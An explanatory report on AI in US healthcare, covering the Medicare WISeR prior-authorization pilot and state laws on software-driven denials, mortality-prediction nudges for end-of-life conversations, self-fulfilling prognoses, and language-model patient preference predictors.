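Zyter replied that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review, and Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, so Ohio's early approvals can't be evidence that the AI worked well. In June CMS ordered Virtix to submit a plan to fix its slow reviews, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

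Senator Maria Cantwell published the most detailed figures on delay, which come from Washington hospitals, in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* in April 2026. The University of Washington's medical system reported waiting 15 to 20 days for a response. Before the pilot, it waited three days for standard requests and one day for urgent ones. In a survey of 16 hospitals by the state hospital association, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks.

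Cantwell opposes WISeR, and the hospitals have a financial interest in fewer reviews. The survey is unclear about whether the two weeks covered only the approval or the whole wait for a procedure. But CMS's own records, which include a request that went unanswered for 83 days, support the general complaint.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, waited more than seven weeks for a steroid injection. In the meantime he couldn't leave the house or drive, and he offered to pay for the injection himself, without success. The vendor refused the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, after his clinic had challenged the refusal, so a count of final decisions would record his case as an approval.

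### The case for the pilot

CMS defends the pilot partly on safety grounds, because an unnecessary procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection. It says that some doctors provide expensive treatments to patients who are unlikely to benefit. The pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, and doctors who request approval first know before treatment whether Medicare will pay. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS centre that runs the pilot, said in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

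Medicare does pay for wasteful care, though the amount is uncertain. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) cites an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The larger figure of $34.0 billion in improper payments in traditional Medicare in 2026 is less relevant. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* explains that this figure includes payments for appropriate treatments with missing paperwork and is not an estimate of fraud.

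*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, predicted that the pilot would have a modest effect in its first year. The targeted services made up 5.3% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services in 2024, and only 207,500 patients in the six states used them. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of that spending. Prior authorization doesn't lower prices, and the average price per skin substitute service had risen by 820% since 2019, while use had risen by 84%. On the day the pilot began, CMS also introduced a fixed payment rate for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90% nationwide.

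Early results suggest that the pilot has affected treatment more than the budget. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a research letter in the journal JAMA, which found that use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six pilot states compared with other states. Steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% between January and June. Use of services without the new requirement did not change significantly, which makes prior authorization the likely cause.

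If the number of patients fell in line with the number of services, roughly 40,000 fewer people would get one of these treatments in a full year. Apart from skin substitutes, the services cost $2.0 billion nationwide in 2024, and about a fifth of the patients live in the pilot states. A 20% fall in spending there would save a modest amount, around $80 million a year before the vendors take their share.

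The researchers couldn't tell whether the treatments patients went without were wasteful or needed, because billing data doesn't show the difference. This is the most important unanswered question about the pilot. Records of those patients' pain, mobility and later surgery would help to answer it.

### WISeR in Congress

On 12 May 2026 Congress's audit office concluded that WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. This allowed Democrats to seek its repeal under a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. The Senate rejected the attempt on 16 July by 50 votes to 46. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines.

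Opposition to WISeR is bipartisan. In June the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment to a spending bill that would ban federal spending on WISeR and similar pilots. The bill stalled, and a temporary spending law kept the pilot running until at least 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, but a repeal would still need the president's signature. A funding ban in the next spending bill is probably more realistic.

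CMS may instead expand the pilot. A June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A three-week delay would matter far more for some of these than for most of the current services.

### Laws against refusal by software alone

A federal rule that took effect in 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a 2024 federal rule for the principle that AI should not be the sole basis of a denial. CMS guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use software to predict a patient's length of stay, as nH Predict does, but bars them from ending post-hospital care based on that prediction alone.

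The rule came too late for most of the refusals in the Lokken case, which date from 2022 to March 2024. The case's surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's policy documents, not on the rule. The rule also doesn't cover the WISeR pilot, because traditional Medicare is not a private plan. CMS's own terms for the pilot require clinician review.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied since January 2025. Software used to review treatment requests must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Several states passed similar laws in 2025. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision even in part, while Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

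Federal law generally overrides state laws for employers that pay their workers' medical costs directly and for Medicare Advantage, as it did with most of the claims against UnitedHealth. Whether Texas's strict law protects a patient therefore depends on who provides the insurance.

Rules about who signs a refusal also miss much of the software's influence. Software can choose which requests to approve at once and which need closer review, suggest when to review a stay, and summarise the records the doctor reads. None of these steps is a refusal, and the doctor who signs may spend very little time on the file. "Sole basis" is a particularly weak standard, because an insurer can meet it by adding one other reason to the software's recommendation. The Texas wording is stricter, but a regulator would still need records of what the software recommended and how often doctors disagreed.

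A vendor can also leave a request unanswered for weeks without any clinician having to review it, and the patient goes without treatment just as after a refusal. California's law covers delays that software causes on grounds of medical necessity, but it may not cover those caused by a broken website or an unsent letter. A signature requirement doesn't change how the vendor is paid, so it can't remove the incentive to refuse.

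Patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe systems that could write a prior authorization request, decide it, appeal a refusal and review the appeal, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. A patent doesn't show that a company uses the technology, but an insurer could automate nearly all of this process and still satisfy most of these laws by having a doctor approve the refusals.

Federal policy may also weaken the state laws. On 13 November 2026 CMS published a non-binding plan for AI in medicine, which the administration calls "clinical super intelligence". National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) reports that CMS wants a national standard to replace state-by-state regulation. The plan mainly concerns AI in patient care, but a broad national standard could also displace state limits on AI in coverage decisions.

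## Predicting death to prompt conversations about care

Hospitals also use predictions to offer care to patients who might otherwise miss it. A mortality model estimates the probability that a patient will die within a set period, such as six months. If the risk is high, the hospital's software alerts a doctor or nurse, who decides whether to talk with the patient about how the illness is likely to progress, what matters most to them and which treatments they would want. Cancer doctors call this a serious illness conversation.

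Most people with cancer die without a record of a conversation about end-of-life care. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) say one reason is that doctors are often too optimistic about how long patients will live. They cite research in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within 6 to 12 months.

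### From the health record to a text message

Manz and colleagues tested a model in the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. Every Thursday morning, the program used the coded parts of patients' health records to calculate the risk of dying within 180 days for everyone with an appointment the following week. It then sent each clinician a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, excluding anyone below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had switched off the reminder for that patient or had already had the conversation in the previous two months. Patients received no message, and the system did not follow up if a clinician ignored the reminder.

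The 10% cut-off is low, which suits a hospital that considers a missed conversation much worse than an unnecessary one. It also means most flagged patients will live. The trial's long-term results include the deaths among flagged and unflagged patients. For every 1,000 patients, they work out as follows.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 71 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 860 | 890 |

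About 65% of the flagged patients were still alive at the end of follow-up, which was not exactly 180 days for each person. The model did not flag 30 of the 69 people who died. A doctor who took the text message to mean "this patient is dying" would usually be wrong, but none of this makes the model faulty, since nine in ten patients with a 10% risk of dying should survive.

### The Pennsylvania trial

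The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the new system, but in random order. Nine clinics took part, split into eight groups. None had the system for the first four weeks, and then two more groups started every four weeks until all had it by week 17. Researchers could compare clinics that had started with those still waiting, which helps separate the system's effect from a general trend.

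*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed 20,506 patients through week 40. Clinicians recorded conversations in 3.4% of encounters with high-risk patients before the system started and 13.5% afterwards. The rate had been 15.2% in the 16-week results, so most of the effect lasted. Most patients who died still had no recorded conversation, although the share who had one rose from 19.5% to 31.4%.

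The model's predictions don't explain all of the increase in conversations. Clinicians also got weekly emails comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and conversations with patients the model had not flagged rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of encounters. These patients accounted for about 60% of all conversations after the system started. The trial had no group that received the emails and reminders without the model's predictions, so it can't show how much the predictions added.

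The share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Doctors generally regard treatment this late as a sign of poor care, because it has side effects and little time to work. The evidence for the fall is weaker than it looks, because the first figure is based on only 24 patients and the raw difference is small enough to be chance. The difference became statistically significant after adjustment for clinic and time period, which the design requires. Among flagged patients alone, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which narrowly missed significance.

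Other outcomes stayed about the same. About 12% of the patients who died did so in hospital, before and after the change, and 16% to 17% had been in intensive care during their last 30 days. Around 60% enrolled in hospice, which provides comfort-focused care near the end of life, for an average of 24 to 26 days. The trial shows that the system produced more conversations, but not whether patients felt better for them, because the researchers didn't measure mood or quality of life.

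### Hospital wards

A message can have a larger effect when a person sends it. On a patient's second day at a community hospital in St Louis, a model estimated the risk that they would die or be discharged to hospice within 30 days. A member of the research team checked the records of patients who scored above 0.25, chose up to four a day and contacted their doctors by secure chat. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that 60% of these patients had a documented discussion of care goals, compared with 16% of similar patients at three nearby hospitals. The study wasn't randomised. It also counted discussions over a whole hospital stay, so the 60% isn't comparable with Pennsylvania's 13.5% per encounter.

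Mayo Clinic's tool predicts which hospital patients need palliative care, whether or not they are likely to die soon. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the palliative care team now sees a hospital-wide "heat map" of patients with signs of unmet need, such as pain or a caregiver under stress. A team member monitors the output and adjusts for staffing, and the software prepares a referral order that the patient's own doctor can accept or ignore. Jacob Strand, who chairs palliative care at Mayo, said doctors were sceptical of recommendations when his team hadn't first built a relationship with them.

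Becker's also repeats Mayo's headline results from a randomised trial: 44% more timely referrals, 25% fewer readmissions within 60 days, 28% fewer within 90 days, and better quality of life. The trial paper, *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*, makes more cautious claims. Wilson, Ramar and colleagues tested the tool in 12 nursing units at two hospitals between August 2019 and November 2020. The 44% figure is reasonably well supported, and refers to the increase in the rate of palliative care consultations (95% confidence interval 11% to 92%).

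The readmission figures are weaker. Wilson and colleagues call them exploratory, and they are reductions in odds, which exaggerate the fall in the rate when an outcome is common. If 30% of patients would normally return within 60 days, an odds ratio of 0.75 would lower that to about 24%, a relative fall of 19%. The analysis also left out a third of the 2,544 randomised patients. Quality of life isn't among the outcomes in the trial's abstract. Mayo Clinic says the trial tested an earlier version of the program, so the results are only indirect evidence about the current one. It is now tracking referral orders, readmissions and symptoms with the current tool, according to CAPC's *How Mayo Clinic adopted an innovative AI tool for palliative care utilization*.

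*Recognising dying* describes Palliative Connect, a study in which a mortality model triggered palliative care consultations for hospital patients. Consultations rose by 74%, but the patients' own medical teams accepted only 57% of those the model triggered. Some refusals may have been good judgement. A team may know that a patient has already discussed their care or is going home that afternoon, and a model can't take this into account unless someone has recorded it.

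### Combining the model with the doctor's opinion

Doctors have their own simple screening method, the surprise question: "Would you be surprised if this patient died in the next 6 months?" *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' answers with predictions from a model called GEST in 3,479 emergency patients aged 65 or over. GEST uses laboratory results, vital signs, demographic details and medical history.

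Of these patients, 13.3% died within six months. For every 1,000 patients, the surprise question would flag about 111 of the 133 who died, but also 427 who survived. With its cut-off set to find the same number of deaths, GEST would flag 334 survivors, avoiding 93 unnecessary referrals. Three-quarters of the patients it flagged would still survive.

Adding the doctor's answer to the model raised its AUC, the measure of ranking also used for credit scores, only from 0.79 to 0.80. But it made the predicted probabilities more accurate, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual risk from about four percentage points to one. Haimovich and colleagues propose using the model alone for patients at clearly low or high risk and asking doctors only about those in between. By their calculations, as few as 5% of patients would need a doctor's answer.

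This would save doctors a lot of time, but nobody has yet tried it on real referrals. Doctors had answered the question for only 38% of eligible patients, and those patients may differ from the rest. A yes-or-no answer also leaves out much of what a doctor knows, so the small gain in ranking doesn't show that clinical judgement has little to add.

### How far the wider field has got

Few mortality models have reached the stage of the Pennsylvania or Mayo tools. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies published up to February 2026, of which 42% focused mainly on mortality and survival, usually over six months or a year. Of the 121 studies, two-thirds tested a model only on data from where it was built, and 17.4% reached live testing or clinical use. Only seven were randomised trials or other interventional studies.

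Zaidi and colleagues also found that 86.8% of the studies didn't address whether the model worked equally well for different groups. This matters even when the model only prompts an offer to talk, because one that underestimates risk for Black patients, for instance, would leave more of them without a conversation. Its overall accuracy could still look good. The Pennsylvania trial is somewhat reassuring about the whole system, since conversations increased in every subgroup and the effect was larger for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. But those results don't show whether the predictions were equally accurate across groups.

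### When a prediction makes itself true

Suppose a model predicts that 100 intensive-care patients will die. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, who all die, and continue treating the other 20, of whom 15 die. The model looks 95% right, but only 75% of the patients who stayed on treatment died. If the other 80 had the same chance of surviving with treatment, 20 of them would have lived, and the model would have been right about only 75 of the 100.

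The 80 were probably sicker, so the true figure may be above 75, but the records are consistent with anything from 15 deaths under continued treatment, if all 80 would have lived, to 95, if none would have. A lender knows that it has no repayment records for the people it refused. This hospital has 80 recorded deaths that all look like correct predictions, and if it retrains the model on them, the next version will assign similar patients an even higher probability of death.

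*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctor and family agree to withdraw life support. The decision may well be reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, and doctors will give the next patient like Hans the same prognosis.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves. Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital that wants to avoid pointless treatment might reserve radiotherapy for those with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

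Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients have slow tumours, half have fast ones, and the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy. Six-month survival was 70% for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The model learns these figures, and the hospital stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Survival with slow tumours stays at 70% because radiotherapy did nothing for them, but survival with fast tumours falls to 20%. Ten more people in every 100 die within six months. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart.

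The proof covers a simple setting with two types of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In this setting, if treatment never makes anyone worse off and the hospital now gives it only to patients with good predictions, the AUC can't fall. A rise in AUC alone doesn't show whether the change helped patients, because it can occur when a hospital that treated everyone withdraws a helpful treatment from some patients, or when a hospital that treated no one starts giving it to some.

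A useful model can also appear less accurate because doctors act on its predictions. If they give cholesterol drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those people will have one than the model predicted. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw the model.

A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, would expose the radiotherapy problem, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But a model also loses calibration when its use improves treatment and patients do better than predicted. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before use stays calibrated afterwards only if it changed no treatment that affects the outcome. They therefore want hospitals to monitor patients' treatments and outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. The best test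 is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it.

### Evidence from cardiac arrest

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from doctors' own prognoses after cardiac arrest, when they often have to decide within days whether to continue life support. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and admitted to a Pittsburgh hospital. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know what full treatment would have achieved. Most of these had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The others had died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after less intensive treatment.

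Thirty-eight international experts reviewed these deaths in groups of three or four and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, a very low threshold, but the whole group did so in only 15.9%. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases, but the whole group did so for only 18 patients.

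The experts thought that most of these patients had almost no chance, while a minority might have lost a real one. These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and their experience came from hospitals where early withdrawal is common. The timing of withdrawals is also a concern, because a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake, but half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours.

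Studies of patients whose treatment continued are more reassuring about careful prognosis. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. A single warning sign could mislead. Of the 29 patients who were tested in the first week and later had a good outcome, 5 lacked normal eye reflexes. But no patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

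The study included only 33 good outcomes, so its result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. It also left out patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment early, though their test results resembled those of patients who did badly. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* adds a little support, reporting that a hospital found no unexpected late recoveries among patients it had kept on life support despite a poor prognosis. Doctors can apparently make self-fulfilling errors rare by waiting and combining several tests, but they can confirm this only where some patients with poor predictions are still treated.

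### Why a conversation carries less risk

A prompt to talk doesn't remove any treatment. Most of the flagged patients in Pennsylvania survived, and the hospital could count these false alarms. Patients who can still speak may also ask for every available treatment, and they can change their minds at the next appointment. An unnecessary conversation could be upsetting, but Manz and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a structured guide to these conversations reduced anxiety and depression.

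Under the calibration theorem, a model that stays calibrated is useless for choosing treatments meant to prevent the predicted death. But conversations about care are meant to give patients the care they want, which they can do without changing when patients die. A model can therefore stay calibrated and still be useful for prompting these conversations. A sudden rise in deaths among flagged patients would be a reason to investigate.

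Some risk remains because conversations influence treatment, and the prediction itself can too. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, a cancer doctor expected a six-month mortality prediction to act as "a reality check for the physician" in planning treatment. In St Louis, 20% of the patients whose doctors received a message left hospital with limits on resuscitation or other treatment, compared with 7% of the comparison group. The difference could have other causes, since it largely disappeared when Chi and colleagues adjusted for differences between the hospitals before the messages began.

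Patients may have chosen those limits freely after an honest discussion, which is the purpose of the conversation. But a doctor could present a 35% risk of death as near certainty, leading the patient to give up a treatment that would have worked. Deaths within 30 days were no more common in the St Louis group (11 of 168 patients) than in the comparison group (18 of 168), but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The Pennsylvania trial didn't compare survival with and without the system.

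Careful wording can help. Pennsylvania's list described the flagged patients as people "who may benefit from" a conversation, and Mayo's tool doesn't forecast death at all. A hospital should also refuse to reuse the score for other decisions. During a ventilator shortage, for example, managers might want to reserve ventilators for patients with a low predicted risk of death. If they used Pennsylvania's 10% cut-off, about two-thirds of the people they turned away would be patients like those who survived in the trial. Many of them would die without a ventilator, and their deaths would appear in the records as correct predictions.

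## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

After a severe stroke or cardiac arrest, a patient may be unable to discuss their care, and a surrogate has to work out what they would have wanted. A patient preference predictor is a model that estimates what the patient would choose. Researchers have tested several prototypes, but only on simulated patients or on people who could still answer for themselves.

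### How often surrogates are right

An advance directive can spare the surrogate much of the guesswork, but few people leave one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), replying to critics of a predictor they had proposed, write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that decades of campaigns have barely changed this. They also cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that planning ahead changes treatment decisions near death or makes patients more likely to get the care they wanted. The problem is partly practical, because clinicians often can't get hold of a form completed elsewhere and many people don't know they can update theirs (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*).

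The usual figure for surrogate accuracy comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, which found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. In studies of surrogate accuracy, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to a patient, ask whether they would want a particular treatment, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer.

The 32% error rate does not show how often families decide wrongly for real patients, because a real surrogate knows the patient's actual condition and can talk to doctors and other relatives before deciding. It also gives equal weight to stopping treatment the patient wanted and continuing treatment the patient would have refused.

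An accuracy of 68% is also close to what a person could score without knowing anything about the patient. If 70% of people would refuse cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in some scenario, guessing "refuse" for everyone would be right 70% of the time. A predictor therefore has to beat both the surrogates and this simple guess.

Surrogates may also depart from a patient's wishes even when they know them well. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which Nicholas and colleagues gave 5,965 people invented cases of seriously ill older adults and asked what the surrogate should choose. The table shows how often participants recommended life-sustaining treatment.

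| Patient's advance directive | Patient without dementia | Patient with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 15.6% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 66.3% | 41.0% |
| Requests comfort care only | 14.4% | 7.6% |

Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that most study participants recommended against life-sustaining treatment even when a patient with dementia had asked for it in writing. Participants' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seem to be part of the reason. The participants were not deciding for a relative, and real surrogates may follow a patient's wishes more closely. But the results suggest that some surrogates err because they disagree with the patient, and a more accurate prediction of the patient's choice wouldn't correct those errors.

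### Surveys, personal texts and old messages

Suppose a 71-year-old retired teacher has had a major stroke. He can't communicate, is on a ventilator, and left no advance directive. His daughter has to decide whether to continue treatment.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a population predictor for such cases in 2014. Researchers would first survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record details such as age and sex. A statistical model would learn how the answers vary with those details. The hospital would then enter the teacher's details, without needing anything he had ever written or said. The model might estimate that 64% of similar people would refuse long-term ventilation.

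Critics objected that this treats him as a member of a group and ignores his own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Rid and Wendler, responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a personalised predictor. Developers would collect the teacher's emails, blog posts and medical records, and perhaps interviews or questionnaires he had completed for the purpose. They would fine-tune a large language model on this material, training it further so that its output becomes more like his writing. They could give important documents more influence by training on them repeatedly. A clinician would then describe the stroke and the likely outcomes and ask the model what he would choose. His daughter and the doctors would treat the answer as one piece of evidence.

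Ideally, the teacher would have agreed to this while he was well. Earp and colleagues suggest that if he hadn't, his surrogate could give permission or the developers could use only what he had posted publicly. The hospital could run an open model on its own computers so that nobody outside received his messages.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) faces a dilemma. If a patient wrote about how he would want to live after a stroke, his family would do better to read what he wrote. If he didn't, a model fine-tuned on his other writing fills the gap with patterns from other people's. It then works much like a predictor based on population data, except that the answer sounds like him.

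Reading a lifetime of messages by hand is impractical, so Marchegiani proposes a retriever. It converts each passage the patient wrote into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the medical question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest vectors. It then sorts these into statements for and against the treatment and shows them word for word, with their date, source and context, without generating an answer.

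In the teacher's case, the retriever might find a 2016 email, written after his brother's stroke, in which he told a friend he would rather die than live like that. It might also find a 2023 message in which he said he had been wrong about his brother, who was enjoying the garden again. A personalised predictor could blend the two into one confident answer, whereas the retriever would show both, and his daughter might know whether he had meant the first seriously.

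The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because evidence comes in degrees. The teacher may never have mentioned ventilators, but he may have stopped a course of chemotherapy, complained about every hospital stay and said that he lived for reading. A good model might combine these hints better than his daughter could from a list. Selecting passages and labelling them for or against also involves judgement. If the retriever misses the 2023 message, his daughter will have only the 2016 email and no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

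### Tests on people who can still answer

The largest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added more detailed information about personal preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on data from four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

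The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three models beat the participants' own partners. With 1,811 people, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, and the comparison with partners is fair because it comes from the same sample. But 70.6% is still close to the usual 68% for surrogates, and the test covered one treatment in one country. Even the personalised model used survey data, not anyone's letters or emails.

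P4-DT, a personalised system described in August 2026, scored higher, with 81.7% accuracy on 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. One yes-or-no answer per patient couldn't produce that figure, so it must average several answers per person. Those answers aren't independent, since someone with unusual views may be hard to predict on every question. If accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 94%, and the true accuracy could be barely better than the usual surrogate score or far above it.

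Twelve patients are enough to show that a system works at all, but not to find its less common failures. If it failed badly for one patient in ten, a test of this size would have a 28% chance of missing every such patient. Researchers would need roughly 650 pairs, with one answer per patient, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 68% to 75%.

Sim and colleagues ran workshops in Singapore in which 15 people aged 40 or over trained an agent, based on GPT-4o, to make resuscitation decisions for them. Each participant worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. Participants agreed with 86.7% of the agent's decisions, which would be 65 of 75.

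This was an easier task than the one the teacher's daughter faces, because the participants had just told the agent what mattered to them. The scenarios may also have made agreement likely, since two had a fairly good prognosis and three involved advanced decline. A fixed rule of choosing CPR in the first two and refusing it in the last three might have matched many participants' choices without using any personal information. The workshops are more informative about what role people would want such an agent to have, which they were meant to explore. Some participants wanted a tool for thinking through their choices, while others imagined an advocate that would speak for them or a proxy whose decisions a person would have to approve.

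### How much personal information adds

Earp and colleagues expect a model trained on a patient's own data to be more accurate than one based on demographics, perhaps by a wide margin. Their best evidence is a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave a language model interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer a social survey as each of them. The model was about 85% accurate. Earp and colleagues say a model that predicted patients' choices this accurately would do much better than most surrogates.

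The two figures aren't comparable. The 85% is relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If they gave the same answer 80% of the time, for example, the model would have matched 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, of their answers. That happens to equal the surrogate figure, but social survey questions are different and often have more than two possible answers. Marchegiani adds that the model in this study was given the interview as input when it answered, which is quite different from fine-tuning on years of scattered messages.

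*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also tested simulated people and found little benefit from personal detail. Models given rich information about each person scored 74.8% on a measure of closeness to the person's real answers, compared with 73.4% for models given no personal information and 62.9% for random answers. The rich information did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone. It did improve the correlation with people's real answers, but that correlation remained modest. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, which is worrying because a model that pulls everyone toward the average will be most wrong about people with unusual wishes.

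*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn one person's moral preferences from 20 of that person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved the models' predictions, although they contained useful information about each person. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82.4% accuracy when respondents had to choose one patient.

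Results for treatment choices are similar. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, predicted about 70% of choices correctly. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. A related conference abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, says that such models surpass caregivers, but it puts typical caregiver accuracy at 50%, well below the 68% in the 2006 review. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later explained in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the 70% came from data in which patients had much the same preferences. Such a result can't show that a model distinguishes one patient from another, which is the purpose of personalisation.

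None of these studies tested a model fine-tuned on a patient's private writing, and newer models may do better. But the expected advantage of personal data is still mostly a hypothesis.

### What hypothetical answers leave out

All of the accuracy figures are based on answers from people who were able to decide, or on simulated answers. A hospital can't check whether a predictor was right about an unconscious patient, because the patient can't confirm the answer and may die after doctors act on it. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, and so may answer differently than they would have before.

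A model that accurately predicts answers to hypothetical questions may be less accurate for incapacitated patients. A healthy 53-year-old in a workshop has to imagine being bedbound, while a patient who has been ill for years has some experience of living with disability. People who take part in surveys may also differ from those who end up on a ventilator without an advance directive. If healthy people misjudge what they would want when seriously ill, a model trained on their answers will repeat the mistake, and testing the model against similar answers will not reveal it.

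The decision at the bedside is also more complicated than a yes-or-no question such as "Would you want CPR?" The teacher's daughter has to consider how likely her father is to speak again, how sure the doctors are, and whether she could decide next week instead. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that, for patients with severe brain injuries, a predictor has to take account of the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships to be clinically useful.

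Earp and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers would ask people who are close to losing capacity for their preferences and compare the answers with predictions based only on earlier data. Where possible, they would ask again after recovery. People about to have high-risk surgery might be suitable, since some will be unable to decide for a time and then recover. Such a study still couldn't include patients who never regain capacity, but it would come much closer to real decisions than a survey does.

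It isn't settled what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if fear would have led them to choose something else. They give the example of a patient who would have refused intravenous drugs because of a terror of needles. A test based on stated choices would count recommending those drugs as an error. Developers may be right to aim for deeper values, but then they can't use agreement with stated choices as the only measure of success. Someone also has to decide which of a patient's choices express their values and which express fear.

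### Correlations, reasons and changed minds

Even an accurate prediction may not respect the patient. Before the Swiss results appeared, Starke and a colleague, Ralf Jox, argued that respecting autonomy means understanding the reasons behind a person's preferences, and that this takes a close relationship. A model could predict that the teacher would refuse ventilation because people of his age usually do, when his own reason might have been different.

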